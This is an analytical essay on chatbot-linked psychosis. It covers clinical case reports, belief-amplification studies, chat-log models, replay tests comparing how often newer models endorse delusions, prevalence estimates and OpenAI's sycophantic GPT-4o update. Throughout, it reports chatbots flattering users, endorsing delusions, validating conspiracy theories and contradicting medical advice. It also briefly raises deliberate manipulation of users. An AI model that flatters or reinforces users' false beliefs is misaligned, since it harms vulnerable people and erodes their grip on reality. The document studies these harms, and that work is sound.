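Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist who worked on the report about Ms. A, distinguishes several explanations for the link between chatbot use and psychosis in López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Heavy chatbot use may simply be a symptom. Sarma has a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, and nobody thinks the showers cause the mania. A chatbot might instead trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, as lost sleep and some drugs can. Or it might hasten or worsen an illness that would have developed anyway. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, he says a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in a person with no underlying vulnerability, but "we don't know for sure".

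A hospital's records would show all of these as a first episode with heavy chatbot use. The explanation that heavy use is a symptom is especially plausible for mania, which makes people talkative, sleepless and full of plans. A chatbot still replies at three in the morning, when friends have stopped answering, so a manic person could send it thousands of messages before anyone noticed a change.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a patient who was clearly ill before he began using a chatbot heavily. A 19-year-old man believed that online media contained coded messages guiding him on a "mission". A clinic diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed medication. His symptoms improved little over six weeks, and his time online grew until he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. A reporter who met him only then would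 have found heavy use, delusions and no earlier episode of psychosis, and might well have blamed the chatbot.

Even a chat log that begins months before the hospital visit may not establish whether the user was already ill. In Aquilina's *Digital Echo Chambers* (2026), a 13-year-old girl had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. It had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she arrived at the hospital with a slight fever, after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia and fluctuating confusion. Infections and other physical illnesses can cause confusion and hallucinations, so her doctors had to investigate physical causes too.

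A chatbot can also make an illness worse without having started it. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his thirties whose manic episode they attribute to drugs. The chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Contradicting medical advice is relevant to judging a chatbot's influence because it could affect whether a patient accepts treatment, whatever caused the illness.

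Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, explains the high share of first episodes without assuming that chatbots create psychosis. She told Psychiatric News that people in the confusing early stage need to make sense of what is happening to them, so "they are hungry for answers". Someone who has had psychosis before may recognise the signs, while someone in a first episode may ask a chatbot why strangers seem to be watching him. This explanation fits the raters' preference for "amplifier" over "catalyst". It also suggests that the chatbot's influence may be strong for a few weeks and depend on an illness that has already begun. Whether strengthening a belief in that state should count as persuasion is a separate question.

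### Why clinicians disagree

Torous, who treats psychosis, expected a surge in patients after reading the press stories, but Harvard University reports that he did not see one. He thinks chatbots are rarely catalysts, and that many press accounts lack medical context, such as a family history of schizophrenia. Clinicians at Vanderbilt, by contrast, began their study because they had noticed more patients with delusions about AI.

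These observations conflict less than they seem to. Twenty-eight cases in about 40 months is fewer than one a month at a large medical centre, and few clinicians would experience that as a wave. Torous also says that people are not coming to hospital blaming AI for their illness. That is weak evidence, because someone who believes a chatbot has revealed the truth to him won't say it made him ill.

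Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues examined 17 cases reported in the press. They found clear delusions but no hallucinations, disordered thinking or other signs of a longer-term illness such as schizophrenia, according to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. The psychiatrist Adrian Preda has compared such cases to monomania, an obsessive fixation on a single idea, according to the AI Incident Database. If they are right, some users have a narrower condition than the word "psychosis" suggests, and a long, flattering conversation could more plausibly produce it.

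The evidence for this is thin, since a news story may leave out symptoms that a psychiatrist would notice. Patients in clinics often have other symptoms besides a delusion. Ms. A's thoughts were racing and disorganised, and the 13-year-old heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. A delusion without other symptoms also doesn't point to a chatbot as its source. The 19-year-old denied hallucinations and had no thought disorder when he was first diagnosed, before his chatbot use escalated.

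Others argue that clinics are the wrong place to look, because most affected people never reach one. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who report "spiritual awakening" experiences that are not mental illness but can still be profoundly destabilising. Østergaard, quoted by Aarhus University, says his records search found only "the tip of the iceberg", though he adds that the search does not establish cause. Allan Brooks stopped believing in his formula with the help of a second chatbot, and a search of hospital records could easily miss someone like him. Surveys can reach such people, and the blogger Scott Alexander tried this by questioning his readers.

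If this argument is right, hospital studies will overstate the role of illness, because hospitals see the people who are ill enough to need them. Press reports probably understate it, since an apparently healthy person who loses touch with reality makes a better story than a patient who relapses.

### A checklist for a new case

The answers to these questions are most useful with dates attached, because many of the same facts can be either causes or symptoms.

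- Did he have an earlier diagnosis of any kind? Medical and prescription records are better evidence than a relative's memory. A record of depression does not make him psychotic, but it does rule out "no psychiatric history".
- Have close relatives had psychosis or bipolar disorder? Families may not know, or may not want to say.
- What drugs was he taking? The question should cover prescribed stimulants, cannabis and recent changes of dose, and a doctor should check for physical illness at the same time.
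- When did he stop sleeping? If he first lost sleep because he was up all night with the chatbot, it contributed to the episode even if exhaustion did most of the damage. If he was already awake for days, the long conversations may have been a result.
- How many hours a day did he use it, and when did that change? The times in a log can answer this far better than he can. A sudden jump may mark the start of an illness or the start of its cause, so it needs comparing with what people around him noticed that week.
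- Which came first, the strange belief or the heavy use? Diaries, emails and messages to friends may contain the belief before it appears in the log. Even a clear order can mislead. The Danish student uploaded his diary about a month before his family noticed a change, which suggests that the chatbot came first, but giving 200 pages of it to a chatbot might itself have been an early sign.
- Did he recover after he stopped? Recovery is some evidence against the chatbot, but people often stop at the moment when they also start medication, sleep properly and give up drugs, and manic episodes can end without treatment. A relapse on returning to the chatbot, with nothing else changed, would be much stronger evidence.

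## Telling a strengthened belief from a new one

Even if a user has no psychiatric history and his chat log is complete, he may have partly formed the false belief before he started talking to the chatbot. Whether the chatbot strengthened that belief or gave him a new one matters for judging how persuasive it is. If chatbots can only strengthen beliefs, anyone using them to spread an idea would have to find people already inclined towards it. If they can also produce beliefs that users would never have reached on their own, many more people are at risk, and someone other than the user could choose what those beliefs are.

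A strengthened belief is hard to tell from a new one, partly because the answer depends on how precisely one describes the belief. Ms. A already wondered whether her dead brother had left an AI version of himself, and the chatbot added the claim about "digital resurrection tools". The same conversation strengthened a general belief and introduced a more specific one.

### Before, after and without the chatbot

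A workable measure needs three numbers: how probable the person thought the claim before the conversations, how probable he thinks it afterwards, and how probable he would by then have thought it without the chatbot. The chatbot's effect is the difference between the last two, which is easiest to express in odds:

effect of the chatbot = odds after / odds without the chatbot

Suppose one user goes from 5% to 50% sure that his chatbot is conscious, another goes from 50% to 95%, and neither would have changed his mind on his own. The first man's odds rise from 1:19 to 1:1 and the second man's from 1:1 to 19:1. Both have multiplied by 19, so equally strong evidence would have moved each man that far. Most people would still say that the first had acquired a new belief and the second had strengthened an old one. Those labels describe where each man started, and are little guide to how strongly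 the chatbot influenced him.

The starting point matters much more when it is very low. If someone starts at 0.1%, a 19-fold rise in the odds brings them to just under 2%. Reaching 95% would take about a 19,000-fold rise.

The third number can change the verdict on a case completely, as these invented examples show.

| What happened | Before | After | Without the chatbot | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
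| The chatbot produced the belief (induction) | 5% | 95% | 5% | 361 |
| The chatbot strengthened the belief (amplification) | 50% | 95% | 50% | 19 |
| An illness would have produced the belief anyway | 5% | 95% | 90% | 2.1 |
| The chatbot kept a passing suspicion alive | 50% | 95% | 20% | 76 |

A simple before-and-after comparison would greatly overstate the chatbot's effect in the case of illness. It would understate the effect on the man with the passing suspicion, who would have lost interest if the chatbot hadn't kept returning to the subject.

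A log gives at best a rough idea of the first two numbers. Nobody can observe the third for an individual, so the Vanderbilt raters who sorted amplifiers from catalysts had to infer it from clinical notes. The measure also fails for someone who reports complete certainty, because his odds are infinite.

### Mutual amplification

The leading theory of delusional spirals is that the user and the chatbot each amplify the beliefs the other expresses, which *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) calls bidirectional belief amplification. Østergaard described the user's half of this cycle, in which the chatbot's agreement makes the user bolder. Dohnány and colleagues add that the chatbot changes too. It bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so a long run of paranoid messages makes paranoid replies more likely. By then the user may also be attached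 to the chatbot and seeing less of other people, who might otherwise contradict them.

They tested the idea by having one copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, talk to another. One copy played a user with some degree of paranoia, who began by asking whether colleagues had left him out of lunch on purpose. The other played a chatbot with one of six manners, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations of ten turns, a one-point rise in the rating of the chatbot's message predicted a 0.37-point rise in the user's next one, and a one-point rise in the user's predicted a 0.45-point rise in the chatbot's.

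This is weak evidence about people, as Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge, because the "user" was a language model that itself tends to go along with its input. They had also instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. But the experiment shows that GPT-4o-mini adapts to a paranoid conversation, so the chatbot's part in the loop is plausible.

The theory takes its misleading name from *folie à deux*, an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. As *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) points out, in the classical version a psychotic "inducer" passes a delusion to a healthy companion, so casting the chatbot as the inducer implies that software can be psychotic. The name also implies that the chatbot gives users a new delusion, while the theory mostly describes users who arrive with a suspicion and leave with a stronger one.

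### What the chat logs add

*The Dynamics of Delusion* tested the theory on the logs of the 19 users described earlier. Users endorsed a delusion in 15.3% of their messages, and chatbots did so in 28.6% of theirs. This gap doesn't show that the chatbots introduced the delusions, because a chatbot that kept repeating a single idea from the user would also have the higher rate.

The two-way statistical model, which fitted the logs far better than one with no influence from chatbot to user, also gives the strength and duration of each influence. Every delusional message adds to a running total, which shrinks by a fixed proportion at each turn. For a user's message:

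log-odds of endorsing a delusion = baseline + (strength × total from the chatbot's messages) + (strength × total from the user's own messages)

A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages. The last column below follows from the estimates in the other two.

| Influence | Strength | Half-life in turns | Effect of one delusional message on the odds for the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 |
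| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 |
| User on his own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 |

In a conversation with no delusional messages so far, a typical participant had an estimated chance of about 5% of endorsing a delusion in his next message. That rose to about 8% just after the chatbot endorsed one. The chatbot's chance of endorsing a delusion rose from about 7% to 21% just after the user did, so users influenced chatbots more strongly than the reverse.

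The researchers emphasise that the chatbot's influence on the user lasts longer than the user's influence on the chatbot, but it also fades quickly. It becomes the stronger of the two after about two turns, yet by the third turn a single chatbot message raises the odds of a delusion in the user's messages by only about 10%. The strongest influence overall was the chatbot's on itself. Averaged over the logs, the chatbots' earlier delusions nearly tripled the odds of another, while their effect on users was equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 1.5. The paper compares the chatbot to a flywheel because it keeps a delusion going after the user has started it.

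If that is right, part of the harm may come from prolonging ideas that would otherwise have faded, like the passing suspicion in the invented examples. A friend would eventually have changed the subject. But the researchers reset every total to zero at the start of each conversation, so their estimates measure persistence only within a conversation, not what the user still believed a week later.

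The better fit of the two-way model shows what statisticians call Granger causality, which doesn't prove that chatbots caused the users' delusions. A change of topic or an illness could produce the same pattern. If a man is becoming manic over a night, and the chatbot is adapting to everything he writes, its messages will be a good indicator of how ill he is. They could then predict his next message without having influenced him.

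The labels may also exaggerate the connection. The labelling model took the preceding messages into account, so it may have counted a reply like "yes, exactly" as endorsing a delusion only because the chatbot had just described one. For about a third of the user messages that the model labelled as delusional, most human raters would have disagreed.

Finally, with 390,447 messages, even a small influence would be enough to reject the rival model. The size of the effect is therefore more informative than the test, and one chatbot message had a modest effect. The logs record what users wrote, not how firmly they believed it, so they don't show whether thousands of such messages together change a person's mind.

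### Changing the chatbot while the user stays the same

An experiment that deliberately drove people into delusions would settle the question of cause, but it would be unethical. *DelusionEval* offers a partial substitute by replaying conversations. Moore and colleagues used 589 stretches of conversation, averaging about 19 messages each. At each user message, they gave a newer model the original transcript up to that point and scored its reply. They then discarded the reply and returned to the original transcript for the next test.

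Every model therefore answered the same people, in the same state of mind, who had written the same words. Differences between the models' replies can't come from differences between users, and they were large. In passages where the original chatbot had endorsed a delusion, the newer models did so at these rates:

| Model | Replies that endorsed a delusion |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% |
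| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o (run again) | 36.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% |

A deluded user's messages make a chatbot more likely to endorse his delusion, but how often it does so depends heavily on the model. This is good evidence that chatbots do more than reflect what users tell them.

The fixed script also limits what the test can show. A user who receives a sceptical reply carries on as though the chatbot had agreed with him, because his next message is already in the transcript. A real user might have had doubts, argued, or switched to a more agreeable chatbot. The test measures how readily the model endorses delusions, not how effectively it changes beliefs.

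The results from Moore and colleagues support the idea that long conversations change a chatbot's behaviour. For GPT-5.4, each additional 100 earlier messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, even after they allowed for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. But another chatbot had written those replies, and GPT-5.4 might never have reached that point in the conversation by itself.

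### Why unrelated users arrive at the same themes

Some people see the similarity of users' beliefs as evidence that chatbots induced them. If users supplied all the content, their theories should be as varied as the users themselves. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) reports looking through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts and repeatedly finding the same few themes. Users announced that their chatbot had "awakened" and posted long manifestos, mostly in the chatbot's words, about spirals, recursion and consciousness. The users included grandmothers, teenagers and successful software developers.

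The timing also suggests that changes to ChatGPT played a part. Lopez found almost nothing of this kind before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April, although GPT-4o had been available since May 2024. People's interests rarely change that fast, while OpenAI changed ChatGPT several times that spring. Lopez thinks an update of 27 March is the most likely cause, since the surge came before the better-known sycophantic update of late April. In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) suggest treating the period of excessive sycophancy as an unintended natural experiment, but note that nobody has yet measured the size of any spike.

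In all 19 chat logs, the user treated the chatbot as sentient at some point and discussed awakening, consciousness or related themes with it at least four times, according to Moore and colleagues. Four is a low threshold, since the users exchanged about 20,000 messages each on average. The central delusions varied more, with about half involving AI sentience and about half involving pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel.

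The users were also less independent of each other than the argument requires. In the few full transcripts that Lopez found, the user had often begun with a "seed", a prompt that someone else had posted to awaken a chatbot. Lopez tried a few seeds on a later version of ChatGPT, and about half worked. A trend of sharing prompts could produce both the common themes and a sudden surge, even without an update.

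Selection could make the themes look more uniform than they are. Someone who believes his chatbot has awakened has a reason to join a forum about AI sentience and post there every day, unlike a man who has privately concluded that his neighbour is poisoning him. Lopez was also looking for accounts of the first kind.

Shared culture also explains some of the overlap. Pollak and colleagues point out that delusions have long clustered around a few concerns, such as being part of something bigger or living in a simulation. People and language models draw on the same stories about these concerns. It is also natural to wonder whether a chatbot is sentient while talking to it. Polls they cite suggest that about 10% of adults already think AI is conscious, so many users won't need much persuading to believe it.

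A user can bring out these themes on purpose. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) describes two long conversations with Claude in which Shanahan introduced consciousness and Buddhism and repeatedly coaxed the model to go further. Awakening became a recurring theme in one of them, months before the surge on Reddit.

Yet some models also drift towards spiritual themes when they talk to each other without human steering, as Pollak and colleagues note. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found that the most common theme on Moltbook, a website where AI agents post messages to one another, was the agents' own sentience and autonomy, which accounted for 30.87% of posts. People set up those agents and could have encouraged the subject. By 2026, models may also have learned it from the manifestos of the year before, some of which users posted to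 influence the training of later models. Pollak and colleagues describe a case that makes this more plausible, in which academics invented an eye disease in two obviously bogus papers and chatbots later presented it to users as real.

Shared training therefore differs from the other replies in allowing that some of the content comes from the model, and ruling out only that the model is pursuing anything by supplying it. Thousands of users were talking to essentially one chatbot, so they would meet the same imagery whenever their conversations turned mystical. *DelusionEval* fits this explanation. In passages where the original chatbot had used themes of awakening or emergence, GPT-4o did so again in 80.6% of replies and GPT-5.4 in 41.1%. The choice of model clearly affects how much mysticism the user gets, although even GPT-5.4 often continued a mystical conversation in the same style.

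Spirals are the best candidate for content that came from the chatbots, because few people would connect them with AI unprompted. The idea that chatbots are sentient is a poor candidate, because many users could have thought of it themselves. But picking up a chatbot's imagery is a smaller change than acquiring a belief. For example, someone who already suspected that his chatbot was conscious and now calls its consciousness "the Spiral" has mainly learned a new word.

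### Moving someone to a belief chosen in advance

Strengthening an existing belief is real persuasion, and the change in odds can be as large as when a belief seems new. But in these cases the user or the model's habits happened to set the direction. A manipulator who wants to instill a particular belief will usually start from much lower odds. Moving someone from a probability of one in a thousand to 95% takes between three and four successive 19-fold increases in the odds, and the person would have to stay equally receptive throughout. The crisis cases can't show that this would happen, because most of these users seem to have welcomed the ideas.

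The manipulator would also have to hold a position when the user objected. In the logs, the user's immediate effect on the chatbot was much stronger than its effect on him, and he may have kept talking partly because it gave way to him. A chatbot that insisted on an unwelcome belief would lose that advantage.

Manipulation is easier when the manipulator can choose the audience. Someone who needed a few people to believe that an AI was conscious and suffering could look for people who already half believed it and strengthen that belief. The cases therefore give more reason to worry about beliefs that some people already lean towards than about beliefs that almost nobody holds.

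## Estimating how many users are affected

The figures range from a few hundred people to more than a million, mainly because they count different things: patients, acquaintances, users in a given week, conversations, or people known to a support group. The hospital searches counted psychiatric patients, so their rates, such as Vanderbilt's 28 in 215,712, can't be applied to chatbot users in general.

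### Asking people about their friends

In 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander asked his readers whether they, their relatives, their co-workers or any of their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. According to Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, he didn't reveal the subject beforehand, so people with a story to tell had no special reason to take part. Of the 4,156 people who responded, 1.7% said yes. Some reported more than one case, bringing the total to 77 cases.

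To turn this into a rate, he assumed that each respondent had about 50 relatives and co-workers in addition to the 100 friends:

4,156 respondents × 150 people = 623,400 people

77 cases / 623,400 people = about 1 in 8,000

He reasoned that chatbots had been popular for only about a year, so he treated the figure as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

Alexander tested the guess of 150 people, which looks like the weak point. He asked the same respondents how many people close to them had an identical twin or were called Michael, and did the same calculation. He got 0.3% for twins, against a known rate of 0.4%, and 1.2% for Michaels, against 1.3% in the United States. Correcting for these slightly low results would move the rate for AI psychosis from 1 in 8,000 to between 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 7,500, a small change for an estimate this rough.

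But people know their friends' names better than their friends' delusions. Alexander acknowledges this and says his figure covers only cases severe enough for friends to notice. Respondents may also have overcounted. They might include a distant acquaintance among their 100 closest friends because they remember his chatbot-related delusions, but they would have no similar reason to include an acquaintance named Michael.

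The rate also depends on two of the other assumptions. The yearly rate would be half as high if the 77 cases happened over two years, and the rate among users would be twice as high if only half of the 623,400 people used chatbots. Alexander offers the number only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it is reasonable to use it that way.

He also asked respondents to describe the cases. Of the 66 descriptions that were clear enough to classify, 6 didn't seem to involve psychosis (some were about people treating an AI as a romantic partner). He sorted the other 60 as follows.

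| What the respondent described | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder | 19 |
| No earlier psychosis, but a major risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
| No known risk factor; took up strange ideas but stayed mostly normal | 16 |
| No known risk factor; became fully psychotic | 6 |

The last row is a tenth of the total, so Alexander estimated a yearly rate of 1 in 100,000 under a strict definition. With only six cases, random error alone makes any rate from about 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 200,000 plausible. "No known risk factor" means only that the respondent didn't mention one.

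The strict rate, though, leaves out the 16 people who took up strange ideas but stayed mostly normal. They probably had something closer to an over-valued idea than a delusion, but they are among the most relevant cases for measuring persuasion. Including them gives 22 of the 60 cases, or about 1 in 27,000 people a year.

Some of the 16 may already have been cranks. Alexander has a relative, a retired businessman with no signs of mental illness, who has his own theory of evolution based on quantum mechanics. Alexander had heard nothing about the theory for years, but the relative is now working on it again, apparently with a chatbot's help. Alexander writes that if he knew the relative less well, he would think the chatbot had caused the theory.

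### What companies find in their own conversations

AI companies can search the conversations themselves instead of relying on friends' reports. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave estimates for three kinds of warning sign. Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics noted that the company's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's users at 800 million a week, and the last column uses that figure.

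| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| An emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some users appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together. The suicide percentage for users covers only explicit signs, while the percentage for messages also includes implicit ones.

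The first row's estimate of 560,000 people covers anyone whose messages showed possible signs of an emergency, including people who had been ill for years and whom ChatGPT may have helped. It is not an estimate of how many people ChatGPT made psychotic. OpenAI also warns that its detection system has to tolerate some false alarms, and with a condition this rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real cases. Suppose that 0.02% of users are really in such an emergency in a given week, and that the system catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 of everyone else. It would then flag 0.018% + 0.050% = 0.068% of users, almost exactly OpenAI's figure, and about three-quarters of them would not be in an emergency. These inputs are invented, but they show that the true rate could be several times lower than the published one. It could also be higher, if the system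 misses many people who hide their symptoms.

The yearly rate can't be calculated from the weekly one either. If the same people showed signs every week, 0.07% of users would be affected in a year. If different people showed signs each week, the figure would be 52 times as high, or about 3.6%. OpenAI could narrow this range by reporting how many separate users it flags over twelve months.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, contributed to a larger study of a somewhat different problem. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations for "reality distortion potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs about reality. The study found severe potential in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. About 1 in 300 contained evidence that the user was severely vulnerable.

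These are mostly measures of risk, because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do. In some conversations, though, Sharma and colleagues found users who had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude validated and had then acted on them. Others had sent personal messages that Claude wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The first group is particularly relevant to the claim that chatbots can change what people do as well as what they believe. But for privacy reasons the researchers could examine only single transcripts, so a user who seemed to adopt a theory in one conversation might have brought it from an earlier one.

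The same restriction makes it hard to convert their rate into a number of people. If every conversation carried an independent 1 in 1,000 risk of being severe, someone who had 200 conversations a year would have an 18% chance of at least one severe conversation. If a few people in delusional spirals accounted for nearly all the severe conversations, the share of users affected would be tiny. The second possibility seems more likely because the users in the crisis cases wrote so much, but this is a guess.

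Complaints would be a poor way to find these conversations, because a user who believes a chatbot when it tells him he is a prophet is unlikely to report a fault. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of positive ratings than usual.

### Cases that a support group has collected

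The Human Line Project, which supplied many of the chat logs described earlier, keeps the best-known list of individual cases. Etienne Brisson, a Canadian, started the project after a relative had a crisis involving AI. By May 2026, the project had gathered 414 cases from 31 countries, according to a BBC report republished by Hiru News. The list is separate from the project's support group, which had around 200 members in January 2026, according to Michigan Public.

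The Logic reports that the project's staff and volunteers look for stories on Reddit and other forums, and send questionnaires to the people affected or to their worried friends and relatives. At the time of that report, the project had documented just over 240 cases. The count later rose to 414, but it is cumulative and rises faster when more people search or more victims hear of the project, so the 70% increase doesn't show how much the problem grew.

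The Human Line Project collected its 414 cases by looking for people who say that a chatbot harmed them or someone they know. OpenAI's estimates of hundreds of thousands of users come from a system that flags messages with possible symptoms, whatever caused them, so it is misleading for The Logic to call the 414 cases a small sample of those users. The cases are a reasonable minimum for how many people have been the subject of such a complaint, but not for how many people chatbots have harmed, because nobody has shown that the chatbot was responsible in each case.

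### What the rates imply for a billion users

Applying the published rates to a round billion gives large numbers even where the rate is very low.

| Source | What it counts | Rate | Number per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten, loose definition | People with signs that friends notice | 1 in 10,000 a year | 100,000 people a year |
| Astral Codex Ten, strict definition | People with no known risk factor who become psychotic | 1 in 100,000 a year | 10,000 people a year |
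| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% a week | 700,000 people in a week |
| OpenAI | Users with explicit signs of suicidal planning | 0.15% a week | 1.5 million people in a week |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe potential to distort reality | Under 1 in 1,000 | Under 1 million conversations |

The first and third rows seem to show seven times as many cases in a single week as in a whole year. The two figures are compatible if most of the people OpenAI flags were flagged by mistake, have a long-standing illness, or have symptoms that their friends wouldn't connect with a chatbot. Alexander's respondents counted only people whose trouble seemed to involve AI, so his loose rate is closer to what most people mean by AI psychosis. Even so, 38 of his 60 cases involved an earlier psychotic illness or a major risk factor, and his survey can't show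 how many of the 60 people would have become ill without a chatbot.

Ten thousand people a year would be a serious public-health problem, and might also be enough to matter to an AI looking for accomplices. That would still be only one user in 100,000, so most heavy users would never have met anyone affected.

### First episodes that would happen anyway

Some people have a first psychotic episode every year, as they did before chatbots existed. A population of a billion includes a great many of them:

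expected first episodes = number of users × yearly rate without chatbots

The yearly rate depends on the users' ages, the country, and what doctors count as a first episode. The calculation below therefore uses three assumed rates, and the true rate very probably falls within their range. The middle rate matches the earlier example, in which 300 of a million heavy users developed delusions. The last column assumes that 2% of users talk to a chatbot for hours a day, and that heavy use is unrelated to illness.

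| Assumed first episodes per 100,000 people a year | Among a billion users | Among the 20 million heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| 30 | 300,000 | 6,000 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |

Even at the lowest rate, 2,000 people a year would have a first psychotic episode during a period of heavy chatbot use by coincidence. That is nearly five times the total number of cases the Human Line Project has collected. Many of these people would have alarming chat logs, because chatbots so readily agree with their users. If people also use chatbots more as they become ill, there would be more such cases, even if chatbots caused none of them.

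This is why a count of cases can't establish cause, even if every case is real and every log is authentic. Chatbots could still cause harm. If they caused psychosis at Alexander's strict rate, they would add 10,000 first episodes a year among a billion users. That would be an increase of about 3% over the middle assumed background rate, which no individual clinic would notice.

A national register might not settle the matter either. A country with 50 million chatbot users and the same middle rate would be expected to have 15,000 first episodes a year, and chance would move that total by about 120 in either direction. An extra 500 cases would clearly exceed chance variation, but a small change in drug use, or in how readily doctors diagnose psychosis, could raise the total by the same 3%.

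The calculation applies only to psychosis. The missing background rate is an even bigger obstacle for over-valued ideas. For example, there is no register of people who privately develop a theory of physics, so nobody can say how many would have done so without a chatbot.

### Data that could establish cause

If chatbots cause psychosis, people who use them more should become ill more often. But illness can also increase use, so researchers would have to measure use well before the first symptoms. For example, they could record how many hours people spent with a chatbot in January, then compare how often light and heavy users had a first episode between July and December. A steady rise from light to heavy users would be good evidence, especially if it remained after the researchers adjusted for earlier insomnia, loneliness, unemployment and drug use. The evidence would be stronger still if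 the rate did not also rise with hours spent on video games or social media.

Sharma and colleagues found a weaker relationship of this kind. The potential for harm mostly rose as factors such as the user's vulnerability became more severe. But the ratings of both came from the same conversations, so they can't show which came first.

Model releases offer a cleaner comparison, because companies choose the date for reasons unrelated to any user's health. If a more flattering model causes delusions, new cases should rise after its release and fall after its withdrawal. To test this, researchers would need to date each case from the first symptoms, since someone may reach a hospital weeks or months later, and follow the same kind of user throughout. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations on which Claude users had submitted feedback, and found that moderate or severe potential for harm became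 more common after May 2025, about when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers don't attribute the increase to those models, partly because different people may have started sending feedback.

OpenAI has the data for a better test. It estimates that its update to GPT-5 in the autumn of 2025 reduced inadequate replies in difficult mental-health conversations by 65%. If such replies had been causing or prolonging many of the emergencies, the share of weekly users with signs of psychosis or mania should have fallen in the following months. To check this, OpenAI would have to apply the same detection system before and after the update, but it warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

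Releasing an update to randomly chosen users first would be better still. A company could give a planned safety update to 10 million users a few weeks early and keep another 10 million on the old model. At OpenAI's rate, the system would flag about 7,000 people a week in the group on the old model. Chance alone would make the two groups differ by about 120, so 350 fewer people flagged in the updated group, a fall of 5%, would be hard to explain by chance. If three-quarters of the flags were false alarms, as in the invented example, that 5% fall could mean that about a fifth fewer people were in a real emergency.

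Even in this test, a less agreeable chatbot may change what users type without changing what they believe. Some would stop mentioning their theory, and others would take it to a competitor's chatbot. The company would need to follow up with some consenting users outside the conversation to find out whether they were actually better.

Outside researchers can't randomise updates, but they can compare patients with similar people who stayed well. The Vanderbilt study couldn't do this, because all 73 patients its raters classified had a diagnosis of psychosis. Suppose that researchers found 200 people in a first episode and 200 healthy people of the same age and sex from the same area. If 40 of the patients and 20 of the healthy group had used a chatbot heavily several months before the patients' symptoms began, the odds ratio would be:

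(40 / 160) / (20 / 180) = 2.25

Patients' odds of having been heavy users would then be a little over twice those of the healthy group. With groups this small, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 4. The researchers would also need the companies' usage records, because a patient who blames the chatbot may overestimate how much he used it, and a healthy person has little reason to remember his use.

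## How agreement alone can make a false belief certain

In the mechanism that researchers propose most often, a chatbot trained to please agrees with a user, who treats its agreement as evidence. This can happen even if the chatbot isn't manipulative and the user isn't ill. The clearest case of such training going wrong is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on Friday 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

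The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes, each beneficial-looking alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

The company's tests missed the problem partly because some of them also measured approval. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that when OpenAI tried several candidate versions on some of its users, people preferred this one and came back to it more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it felt off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks and went with the trial results. Users complained as soon as it was released. When one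 of them mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

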